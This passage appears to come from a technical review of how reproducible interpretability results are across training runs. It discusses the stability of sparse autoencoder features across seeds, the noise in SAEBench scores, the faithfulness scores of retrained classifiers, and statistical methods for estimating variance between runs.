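Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used an SAE with only 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types of step. They trained it five times with different seeds and matched features one-to-one between every pair of runs, using a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.7. On average, 93.3 per cent of the features matched, or 14 out of 15, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.886.

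Training has less choice of features when the dictionary is small. In a dictionary of 15 features, each has to account for a large part of the variation in the activations, so missing an important direction greatly reduces accuracy. In a dictionary of 131,000, many features are rarely active and contribute little, so training can swap them for others with almost no loss of accuracy.

Song and colleagues showed a related effect on artificial data built from 80 known features. SAEs with 160 features matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77, because several learned features could represent the same true one. Agreement was also low when the dictionary was too small, with an average cosine of 0.60 between runs when SAEs with 80 features had to represent 800 true ones.

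The effect of dictionary size therefore depends on the structure of the data. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell from 22 to 9 per cent in one layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6 to 47 per cent in one layer of Pythia. Venhoff and colleagues also averaged the activations over each sentence, which removes much of the detail of individual words. Their 93.3 per cent and the 30 per cent for Llama come from different models and different kinds of data, so the gap can't be attributed to dictionary size alone.

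### The probability that a feature reappears

A comparison of two SAEs gives each feature a yes or a no. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated a probability instead, by training 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. For each feature i of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similar decoder direction:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i, e_j^{(r)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

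Here $e_i$ is the direction of feature i, $e_j^{(r)}$ is the direction of feature j in run r, and the bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. This rule lets several features share a counterpart, but one-to-one matching selected nearly the same features.

On average, a feature had a probability of about 0.75 of reappearing in another run. Most features had probabilities near 0 or 1. About 52 per cent were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. More training did not eliminate the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

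All 96 SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. Paulo and Belrose also kept the order fixed, as did Lim and colleagues, who think this makes features easier to match. Retraining with a new data order might reveal more instability.

Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones and mostly responded to the surface of the text. Automatically generated descriptions used the word "substring" for 39 per cent of unstable features and 11 per cent of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4 per cent of unstable features and 32 per cent of stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues then tested the effect of deleting features, removing four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in activity. Deleting the stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more.

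### Different axes in the same plane

An unstable feature may be one of many equally good ways to describe something that every run finds. Colours make a convenient example. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges hues in a circle. Imagine that the circle lies in a plane, and that two SAEs each have three features for it. The first has directions for red, green and blue, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The second has yellow, cyan and magenta, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each SAE can rebuild any hue exactly from at most two directions:

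| Hue | Directions needed in the first SAE | Directions needed in the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Red (0°) | 1.00 red | 1.00 yellow + 1.00 magenta |
| Orange (30°) | 1.15 red + 0.58 green | 1.15 yellow + 0.58 magenta |
| Yellow (60°) | 1.00 red + 1.00 green | 1.00 yellow |

If the hues in the data are spread evenly around the circle, neither SAE's set of features is better. The closest features from the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match at a cut-off of 0.7. But both sets span the same plane, so comparing the planes would show perfect agreement.

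Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their GPT-2 SAEs. They took equal-sized samples of stable and unstable features and measured how many dimensions each group effectively filled. The unstable features filled 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 dimensions, and the stable features about 80 per cent. The main directions of the unstable features in one run also captured the unstable features of other runs well.

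This is weaker evidence than the colour example might suggest, because the unstable features fill at least 450 dimensions, more than half of the space, and any two groups that large will overlap considerably. In a more convincing test, a classifier trained to recognize unstable features in one run from their directions alone worked almost as well on another run. The unstable features therefore occupy much the same region in each run, although their individual directions change.

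The researchers built artificial data to show that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability. They used 100 known features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The learned groups still spanned more similar subspaces than chance would predict.

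The researchers had put the 20 features in the plane themselves, so failure to recur doesn't prove that there was no true feature to find. They recovered some of the 20 by clustering what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, though they had to know the number in advance. They caution that the model shows one way instability can arise, and that instability in real SAEs may have other causes.

Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded parts of a dictionary were the more stable ones in the small model Pythia 70M, which fits this account less easily. They had expected these features to be unstable, since close neighbours leave room for different choices of axes. Stable features and their counterparts were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates showed almost no correlation. A match therefore identifies a particular feature and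 not just any direction in a shared subspace. But the activation test covered only stable features, so a free choice of axes could still explain the unstable ones.

### Pooling features from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues also used the repeated runs to build a more stable SAE. They pooled the features of several SAEs, dropped any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared. They then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most probable features and trained it on only about 2 million tokens.

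The new SAE reproduced about as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. An SAE built from the least probable features did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training. A pooled dictionary starts from features that individual runs learned, unlike the averaged attributions that Bensmail criticized as "ghost explanations". The brief training made some of these features less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. Pooling requires several full training runs, so it doesn't show that a single run could be equally stable.

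### What a paper about one SAE can claim

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's feature list is one useful way among many to divide up the activations, not an inventory of what the model uses. If so, researchers can still report that a direction in their SAE is active on legal citations and that deleting it changes the model's output. They can't use the list to count the model's concepts, or conclude that the model lacks a concept because the list has no feature for it. One of Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description predicted well when the feature was active. The cosine similarity between this feature and its counterpart in the other SAE was only 0.10. A researcher with only the second SAE could easily have missed the feature.

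The other reading treats the stable features as a finding about the model and the rest as the result of a free choice of axes (an ambiguity of basis). Gerasimov and colleagues give good evidence for the first claim. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share of features collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Stability therefore depends on something the model learned, whereas a feature can have a plausible description without reflecting anything learned. The second claim is less certain, for the reasons above. A paper that adopts this reading should report which of its features recur and interpret the unstable ones as groups. Bhalla and colleagues likewise recommend looking for groups of features that together cover a curved structure such as the colour circle.

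Finding out which features recur normally requires training more SAEs, and a few extra runs give only a rough answer. A feature that reappears in 70 per cent of runs has a 49 per cent chance of appearing in both of two further runs, and would then look perfectly stable. Lim and colleagues use less compute by predicting stability from six statistics of a single run, including crowding and average strength. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their predictor ranks the stable one higher about 87 per cent of the time. The predictor must first be fitted on repeated runs, but it then worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models and somewhat less well on GPT-2.

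A feature can also recur without playing the same role in the model's computation. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends that matching studies test whether removing one feature of a pair has the same effect on the output as removing the other. It also recommends that they report how many pairs pass this test alongside how many have high cosine similarity.

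## Do quality scores and rankings survive retraining?

Explanations can change between training runs while their average quality score stays the same. Suppose a film review contains the words "superb" and "moving", and one run of a classifier relies on "superb" while another relies on "moving". A faithful explanation ranks the word each model relies on first. If deleting that word lowers both outputs equally, the explanations disagree but have the same comprehensiveness. Scores can also differ when the explanations are equally good, as with the two linear models of Edin and colleagues. We therefore cannot infer how much scores vary from evidence that explanations vary.

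The most detailed evidence on scores comes from SAEs. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard suite of quality tests for SAEs. Chanin scored the same trained SAE repeatedly in one experiment and retrained several similar SAEs from new seeds in another.

### What SAEBench measures

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE with, so SAEBench tests indirectly whether the features are useful:

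| Metric | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Trains a small classifier (a probe) to recognize a concept, such as the language of a text, from only k features, and reports its accuracy |
| sae-probes | Does the same on 113 datasets instead of 5, with more careful tuning of the probes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Deletes the N features that matter most to a probe for one profession, and compares the damage with that to probes for other professions |
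| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Trains a probe on biased data, for instance where all doctors are men, deletes the N features most linked to gender, and reports how much of the bias disappears |
| Autointerp | Has one language model describe each feature and another predict from the description where the feature is active |
| RAVEL | Tries to change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others |

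"TPP top-50" means the test deletes 50 features. One of RAVEL's scores, "disentangle", measures whether the other attributes stay the same. SAEBench also has core metrics, such as the mean squared error of the reconstruction. These measure how well an SAE reproduces the activations, which it can do well without having interpretable features.

### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin took a published SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, and ran each test five times with different scoring seeds. The SAE's weights stayed the same, so all the variation in scores came from the scoring process. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between two single scores that Chanin considers reliable.

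| Metric | Standard deviation | Mean score | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.009 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.008 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.022 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
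| TPP top-50 | 0.021 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

For a given standard deviation, the percentage is larger when the mean score is closer to zero. TPP top-50 and SCR top-500 have almost the same standard deviation, but it is 23 per cent of the mean for TPP top-50 and 6 per cent for SCR top-500. Two SAEs would have to differ on TPP top-50 by nearly the whole average score to be distinguishable in a single comparison.

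Some of the noise comes from the choice of features, because Autointerp normally describes 1,000 picked at random. When Chanin used the same 1,000 features every time, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002, which cuts the variance by about three quarters. The reduction was smaller or absent on three other published SAEs, and five repetitions give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

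The noise also depends on the SAE. In Chanin's tables, the standard deviation for SCR top-500 is 0.060 on an SAE for GPT-2 (27 per cent of the mean) and 0.007 on one for Llama 3.1 8B (2.8 per cent). That difference is much larger than he reports in the text, where he writes that the standard deviations vary by at most about a factor of two across the four SAEs. His advice to recompute the threshold for the SAE under study is therefore more important than his estimate suggests.

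### The threshold for two single scores

Suppose a researcher scores SAE A and SAE B once each and gets a difference Δ. If one score has a variance of σ², the difference between two independent scores has a variance of 2σ². Nobody knows σ exactly, so Chanin replaces it with s, the standard deviation of his five scores. An estimate from five scores has four degrees of freedom, so the cut-off comes from the t distribution instead of the normal distribution:

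$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.776 \times 1.414\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

If the two SAEs had the same true score, their measured scores would differ by more than the threshold only 5 per cent of the time. The multiplier would be 2.77 if σ were known, but estimating σ with s raises the threshold by about 40 per cent. For sae-probes with k = 5, the threshold is 0.008, so a gap of 0.005 would not show that either SAE is better.

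Scoring each SAE several times and averaging lowers the threshold. For S scores per SAE, Chanin gives this formula:

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

He then states that the threshold is roughly 1.6s for three scores and 1.0s for five, but the formula gives about 2.27s and 1.46s. His figures match the formula without the factor √2, which accounts for the noise in both SAEs. For example, for TPP top-50 with three scores per SAE, a difference of 0.04 would exceed his threshold of 1.6s (0.034) but not the correct one (0.048).

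Even the correct threshold accounts only for noise in scoring. Suppose two SAEs trained with different methods differ by 0.04 on sparse probing with k = 1, where the threshold is 0.035. A researcher can conclude that these two SAEs probably differ on this test. But the threshold doesn't account for how much the scores would change if she retrained both SAEs, so she can't yet conclude that one training method is better.

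### Retraining four similar SAEs

To measure the effect of retraining, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries so that the first part of the feature list can give a usable reconstruction by itself. The variants differed only in n, the number of partial dictionaries (one to four) drawn at random at each training step. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 300 million tokens of text. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds and scored nine snapshots of each run after a warm-up period, which gave 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 scores for every metric.

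Let $x_{vst}$ be the score of variant v, trained from seed s, at snapshot t. Chanin computes three variances:

$$V_{\text{variant}} = \operatorname{Var}_v\big(\operatorname{mean}_{s,t}\, x_{vst}\big)$$

$$V_{\text{seed}} = \operatorname{mean}_v \operatorname{Var}_s\big(\operatorname{mean}_t\, x_{vst}\big)$$

$$V_{\text{snapshot}} = \operatorname{mean}_{v,s} \operatorname{Var}_t\big(x_{vst}\big)$$

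$V_{\text{variant}}$ is the variance between the four variants' average scores, which is the difference a researcher wants to detect. $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between runs of the same variant, and $V_{\text{snapshot}}$ is the variance within a run. Dividing each by the sum of all three gives its share. The table shows the shares for some of the 34 metrics, and how many different variants scored best across the three seeds:

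| Metric | Variant share | Seed share | Snapshot share | Different best variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 2 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 2 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 2 |
| SCR top-20 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 2 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 3 |
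| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 3 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 2 |
| TPP top-100 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 3 |

A metric can have little scoring noise and still vary a lot between training runs. Rescoring the same SAE changed its sparse probing score (k = 1) by only about 1 per cent, but among the retrained SAEs the training seed accounted for 71 per cent of the variance in that score and the choice of variant for 5 per cent. For TPP top-100, most of the variance was within runs, so the choice of snapshot mattered more than the seed.

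The 3.93s threshold is also too low for a claim about training methods, and the size of the shortfall can be estimated from the shares. Each snapshot has one score for each metric, so its scoring noise should fall mostly under the snapshot share. For sparse probing with k = 1, the seed and snapshot variances together are about four times the snapshot variance alone. The standard deviation of a single score around its variant's average is therefore at least about twice that of the scoring noise, and the threshold would have to rise from 0.035 to roughly 0.07 or more. This estimate assumes that the scoring noise was independent between snapshots and similar in size to that of the published SAE.

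### How large a variant share could arise by chance?

Even if the variants were equally good, their averages would differ slightly by chance, and the variant share would be above zero. Chanin simulated 5,000 sets of 108 scores of pure noise. The variant share exceeded 0.05 in about 21 per cent of the sets, 0.10 in about 2 per cent, and 0.20 in fewer than 0.1 per cent. He therefore treats a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence of a difference between variants, and one between 0.10 and 0.20 as weak evidence.

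Only seven of the 34 metrics had a share above 0.20. Four of them measure reconstruction or the fraction of features in use, and the other three are sae-probes with k = 1, sae-probes with k = 5, and RAVEL disentangle. Twelve more fell between 0.10 and 0.20. The remaining 15 gave no detectable evidence that the variants differed.

The simulation leaves out the effect of the training seed, so the bar of 0.20 is too low for metrics that depend strongly on it. Each variant's average comes from three runs, so even if the variants were equally good, the variance between their averages would be about a third of the seed variance. For RAVEL disentangle the seed share is 0.26, so chance alone would produce a variant share of about 0.09. The actual share of 0.25 is 2.9 times as large, but a standard F test on the 12 run averages requires a ratio of about 4.1 at the 5 per cent level. For sae-probes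 with k = 1 the ratio is about 10, so of these two metrics only sae-probes gives solid evidence that the variants differ.

Comparing the rankings supports this. Chanin ranked the four variants separately for each seed and correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.67 for sae-probes with k = 1 or k = 5, but only 0.20 for RAVEL disentangle. It was 1.0 for the four reconstruction metrics, so every seed gave the same order.

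For nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds, so a researcher who trained each variant once could have picked any of three winners. Chanin notes that this count is not evidence of unusual instability. If the winners were random, all three seeds would give different ones with probability (4 × 3 × 2)/4³, or about 0.38, which corresponds to about 13 of the 34 metrics. Another nine metrics had the same winner with every seed. Only about two would be expected by chance, but several of the nine are closely related and don't count as independent evidence.

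### Stable rankings can still be wrong

Two metrics can rank variants differently even when each ranking is stable across seeds. With every seed, the variant with n = 2 scored best on sae-probes with k = 5, while the variant with n = 1 scored best on the reconstruction metrics. More training runs would not resolve this disagreement, because the metrics measure different things.

TPP top-500 also ranked the variants consistently, with an average correlation of 0.87 between seeds. Its variant share was only 0.05 because the score changed so much during each run, which shows that the 0.20 threshold can also be too strict. But much of that change was a steady decline in the score as training went on, even though reconstruction improved. A metric that gives a barely trained SAE a better score than a fully trained one is hard to trust, even if its rankings are consistent between seeds.

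A metric can have low noise and still test only part of the SAE. The sae-probes test uses only the encoder, so when Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a published SAE, giving each feature the wrong direction, its score stayed at 0.881. An SAE with random weights, adjusted to be equally sparse, still scored 0.745. The sae-probes score can therefore stay steady even if retraining greatly changes the decoder directions, which researchers use to match features between runs. The audit doesn't report how many features its retrained SAEs shared, so it can't show whether the dictionaries changed while the scores stayed the same.

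### Larger differences between SAEs

Chanin also compared four SAEs that differed much more. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens. One SAE of each type averaged 50 active features per token, and the other averaged 100. He trained each SAE once, on 1.5 billion tokens, and took 28 snapshots.

Most metrics separated these SAEs more clearly. Chanin divided the standard deviation of the four average scores by the standard deviation of the fluctuations within a run, after removing the overall trend. The ratio was 14.2 for mean squared error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, and 4.2 for sparse probing with k = 1. It was only 1.8 for autointerp and about 1 for the part of RAVEL that measures whether the intended attribute changes, so a single snapshot would be unreliable for comparing the SAEs on either metric.

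Different metrics also produced more similar rankings for these four SAEs. Among metrics with a ratio of at least 1, the average rank correlation between two metrics was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar variants. The benchmark can therefore help researchers choose between very different designs even when it can't guide the tuning of a single setting.

Each design was trained with only one seed, so a lucky run could have made a design look better than it was. Chanin argues that the differences were large enough for one seed to be broadly sufficient. We can roughly check this using the retrained variants if we assume that the variation between seeds, relative to the fluctuations within a run, is similar in both experiments. For sae-probes with k = 1 or k = 5, the spread between designs would then be more than ten times the standard deviation between seeds, which supports his argument.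 For SCR top-20, the spread would be only about twice the standard deviation between seeds, so single runs could easily rank two designs in the wrong order.

Three seeds per variant are the minimum for separating the variances, and Chanin warns against reading too much into individual shares, especially those between 0.05 and 0.20. All the retrained SAEs came from one layer of one language model, and the four similar variants may still have been improving after 300 million tokens. A larger study could change the positions of many metrics in the middle of the table. The contrast between sae-probes and sparse probing is probably more robust, because the two tests do the same thing and differ mainly in how many datasets they use and how the probes are tuned.

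### Faithfulness scores of retrained classifiers

Research on feature attributions provides earlier, weaker evidence. In *Agree to Disagree*, a 2022 computer vision conference paper, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed repeatedly trained networks to recognize handwritten digits or detect edema (excess fluid) in chest X-rays. They changed the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate, and explained the models with SHAP and integrated gradients.

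Their main results table has a column for the random seed, but it measures the agreement between explanations and not their quality. For each pair of models, the researchers trained a logistic regression to tell which of the two models an explanation came from. If M is its accuracy, the consistency of the explanations is

$$C = 1 - \operatorname{mean}\big(2\,|M - 0.5|\big)$$

where the mean is over all pairs. C is 1 when the classifier can only guess, and 0 when it always identifies the model. DenseNet-121, the network for X-rays, had a consistency of 0.33 across seeds, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 83 per cent. A support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier, had 0.94 on the digits. A low value does not mean that the explanations highlight different parts of the image, because a classifier can also exploit small but systematic differences.

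Watson and colleagues also computed quality scores for each trained model. One was infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here φ is the attribution for input x, f is the model's output, and I is a random change to the input. The attribution predicts that subtracting I from x will lower the output by $I^\top \phi$. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better.

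The first preprint, *Agree to Disagree* (2021), lists the infidelity of the SHAP explanations for every trained model. The table below includes only runs that differed in their training seed, and the last column is computed from the listed values:

| Model | Consistency of explanations | Infidelity of each run | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, digits | 0.94 | 0.21, 0.62, 0.91 | 61% |
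| DenseNet-121, chest X-rays | 0.33 | 0.47, 1.00, 1.00, 1.07 | 32% |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.06 | 0.0014, 0.0016, 0.0018, 0.0020, 0.0020 | 15% |

Scores were least stable for the model with the most consistent explanations and most stable for the model with the least consistent ones. Three to five runs per model are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result confirms that the stability of explanations does not determine the stability of their scores.

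The SVM result is odd, because models with nearly identical explanations should have similar infidelity. Scoring noise may be responsible, since the score is an average over random changes to the input. But each model has only one score, so we can't tell scoring noise from between-run variance. Rescoring each model a few times, as Chanin did with his SAEs, would have shown how much of the variation was scoring noise.

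Rankings of similar models depended on the run here too. Two ensembles of DenseNet-121 networks had infidelities of 1.04 and 0.73. With one of its four seeds, a single DenseNet-121 would look more faithful than both ensembles, but with the other three it would look less faithful than the better ensemble. The convolutional network's infidelity was hundreds of times lower than DenseNet-121's with every seed. However, infidelity is in squared units of the model's output, so part of that gap may come from a difference in output scale.

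Across all their experiments, Watson and colleagues found only weak correlations between a model's consistency and its quality scores. The correlation was 0.4 for infidelity and −0.3 for sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They conclude that quality scores cannot detect inconsistency between models, which is unsurprising because each score is calculated for one model at a time. They also conclude that the inconsistency comes from training the networks and not from the explanation methods. This second conclusion requires the explanations to be faithful, which the infidelity values can't establish without a standard for how low they should be.

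### Which seed did the study change?

Some newer studies report how stable scores are across "seeds" without retraining the model being explained. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) found that the insertion and deletion scores of most attribution methods barely changed across three random seeds. These scores track a model's output as pixels are added or removed in order of importance. The seeds appear to control the attribution methods, so the result doesn't show whether scores survive retraining.

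*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a much less stable score, the correlation between the importance SHAP gave to SAE features and the measured effect of intervening on them. With one random draw of candidate features, the correlation was −0.083, which suggested that SHAP did slightly worse than chance. Over ten draws, it averaged +0.264, with a standard deviation of 0.184. Changing which features were tested was enough to reverse the sign, without any retraining.

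*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looks for shortcuts, cues that help a model only because of a quirk in its data, by correlating how different models' attributions rank the regions of an image. When the models were retrained from new seeds, two of the three correlation scores were highly stable and the third somewhat less so, even though attribution maps can vary from run to run. Averages over regions and images can therefore be steadier than individual maps, but these correlations do not measure faithfulness.

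*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) fine-tunes ten models from different seeds and measures an attribution method's overall bias, such as a preference for frequent words, and how consistent that bias is between runs. The same design would suit faithfulness scores, but a study of faithfulness would also have to use the same method of removing features throughout. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods on insertion and deletion depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels, so a ranking could survive retraining and still change with the replacement.

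Even a large difference between models is hard to interpret without an estimate of the variance between training runs. Edin and colleagues normalized their scores to make models comparable, but found that the best attribution method had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT classifier and 0.44 for a RoBERTa classifier on long Yelp reviews. They suggest that the way RoBERTa processes text may fit the assumptions of attribution methods less well. The gap of 0.31 may be too large to be caused by the random seed, but attributing it to the architecture requires scores from several fine-tuning runs of each model.

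## How should variation between training runs be measured?

To measure variation between training runs, a team trains a model R times, scores each trained model's explanations of n instances, and works out how much of the spread in the average scores comes from training. The team first has to decide which sources of randomness to vary, because a source that stays the same in every run adds nothing to the measured spread.

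### Deciding what to vary

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much each source of chance changes a model's test performance. They used five tasks: classifying small images, outlining objects in photographs, judging the sentiment of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting whether a peptide binds to an immune-system protein. For each source, they trained 200 models, varying only that source's seed. They repeated the hyperparameter search only 20 times because each search could require training 200 models.

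Sampling the data caused the most variance. Changing only the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. Repeating the hyperparameter search caused, on average, about as much as changing the initial weights. These variances do not add up to the total, because the sources are not independent.

Resampling the data changed both the training examples and the test examples. On the three classification tasks, the resulting variance was close to what the size of the test set alone would produce, so much of it probably came from the choice of test examples. All these results concern predictive performance, and the sources of variance could rank differently for explanation scores.

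Many teams vary only the initial weights. Bouthillier and colleagues use a formula for the variance of an average over k runs to show why this helps so little:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{v}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\, v$$

If v is the variance of a single run's result and ρ is the correlation between two runs that share fixed choices such as hyperparameters, the variance of the average over k runs approaches ρv as k grows. For example, if the team tunes the hyperparameters once and happens to find a very good setting, every run benefits, and averaging over more runs does not remove the advantage. With ρ = 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.6v for five runs and 0.505v for a hundred. It never falls below 0.5v, which is the variance of the average of two independent runs.

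The results on the five tasks were similar. Even on the task where varying only the initial weights helped most, the average over many runs was about as precise as the average over two runs with every source varied. Varying only the data split gave the precision of 2 to 10 such runs, and varying everything except the hyperparameters gave the precision of 2 to 100, depending on the task. A hundred runs took 1,070 hours with a separate hyperparameter search for each run, and 21 hours when they shared the result of one search. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend varying as many sources as possible, even if the team can run only one search. Varying the data split and the data order as well as the initial weights requires no extra training.

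Fixed choices also make the error they cause hard to detect, because runs that share them produce similar results. If each result has variance v and any two have correlation ρ, the expected sample variance is only v(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5 and a hundred runs, a standard error calculated from the sample variance would be about a tenth of the correct value.

Neither problem arises if the claim names the fixed choices, because the formula's second term then no longer applies.

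### Checking that the runs are equivalent

Fine-tuning occasionally fails, and a failed model's explanations would inflate the variance, so the team checks that its R trained models have equivalent accuracy.

This check can miss real differences when the test set is small. If two models are each about 95 per cent accurate on separate sets of 1,000 articles, the difference between them must be about 1.9 percentage points to be statistically significant. Using the same articles for both models usually makes the test more sensitive. It is better to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and to use enough test articles to detect it. If the team excludes runs that fail the check, its claim covers only runs that pass.

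Models with equal accuracy can still differ. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of how typical a trained model is of its training method. A two-class classifier computes a number for each class, and the gap between the two numbers determines the label. The test compares the distribution of these gaps across all test inputs with the average distribution over many runs. With a large test set, a standard significance test often rejects a model because of tiny differences, so Banerjee and colleagues calculate what share of the test inputs they would have to discount for the model to pass as typical. They report that this share is more informative than accuracy alone.

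The method works with any number computed for each input, so a team could apply it to explanation scores. But it compares whole distributions, so it would not detect whether two models gave their high scores to different texts.

### Five runs with new instances for each

Suppose a team fine-tunes a classifier five times and scores each run's explanations on a new sample of 200 articles. The average scores for the five runs are 0.61, 0.64, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.61, with an overall mean of 0.62. Within each run, the scores of individual articles have a standard deviation of 0.20.

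The variance of the five averages is

$$\frac{(-0.01)^2 + 0.02^2 + (-0.04)^2 + 0.04^2 + (-0.01)^2}{5-1} = 0.00095$$

The averages would differ somewhat even if the five models were identical, because each comes from different articles. An average of 200 scores with a variance of 0.20² = 0.04 has a variance of 0.04/200 = 0.0002. Subtracting this gives the between-run variance:

$$0.00095 - 0.0002 = 0.00075$$

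The between-run standard deviation is the square root of the between-run variance, about 0.027. If the models did not differ, a ratio as large as 0.00095/0.0002 = 4.75 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries, which is good evidence of real variation between runs.

For the standard error of the overall mean, the team should use the full variance of 0.00095, because the choice of articles affects the mean too:

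$$\sqrt{0.00095/5} \approx 0.014$$

With five runs, the 95 per cent interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean (from the t distribution), or from about 0.58 to 0.66. Treating all 1,000 scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.20/√1000 ≈ 0.006 and an interval of 0.61 to 0.63. This interval is too narrow because the 200 scores from each run share the same run effect, so they are not independent evidence about the training method.

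When the between-run variance is small, the subtraction can give a negative number. Researchers usually report zero instead, but a zero estimate doesn't show that the runs are identical.

The calculation doesn't separate scoring noise from differences between articles. To separate them, the team has to score the same explanations again with new scoring seeds. *The FID Lottery* (2026) applies this design to image generators, with 25 training seeds and 10 sampling seeds per trained model. FID measures how closely generated images resemble real ones. Retraining changed FID 3.2 times as much as generating new images from the same model. The 25 models' average FIDs ranged from 33.75 to 35.42, while the noise in a single score was about 0.14.

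### Scoring every run on the same instances

Teams usually explain the same articles in every run. An article that scores high under every model then raises all five averages equally, so it adds nothing to the differences between them. Subtracting 0.0002 would remove too much. The correct formula uses $s_i^2$, the variance of article i's score across the runs:

$$\hat\sigma_a^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(s_{\text{means}}^2 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2\right)$$

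If the five averages above had all come from the same 200 articles, and $s_i^2$ had averaged 0.011, the between-run variance would be 0.00095 − 0.011/200, or about 0.0009, with a standard deviation of 0.030.

The standard error is still 0.014 for a claim about the training method on these 200 articles, but it rises to 0.018 for a claim about articles in general. The choice of articles matters more for the general claim than before, because the team has 200 articles instead of 1,000. About 0.03 of the within-run variance of 0.04 would come from article differences shared by all the runs, which adds 0.03/200 to the squared standard error. Reusing articles still helps when the team compares two methods on the same articles, because the shared article effects cancel.

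In Reveron-Fonseca's example, estimating the gap between two game-playing agents to within 5 percentage points would take 21 training seeds for a claim about only his 64 test maps, and 178 for a claim about new maps.

Some studies use different instances for some of the runs, so a difference in results could come from the instances or from the runs. *Phantom Gains* (2026) measures how many problems a language model unlearns for each one it learns when it trains on its own answers. The ratio was 0.61 for one training seed on the full problem set, and 1.53 and 1.33 for two others on a subset of 175 problems. Rescoring the first seed on that subset gave 0.55, so the choice of problems did not explain the difference.

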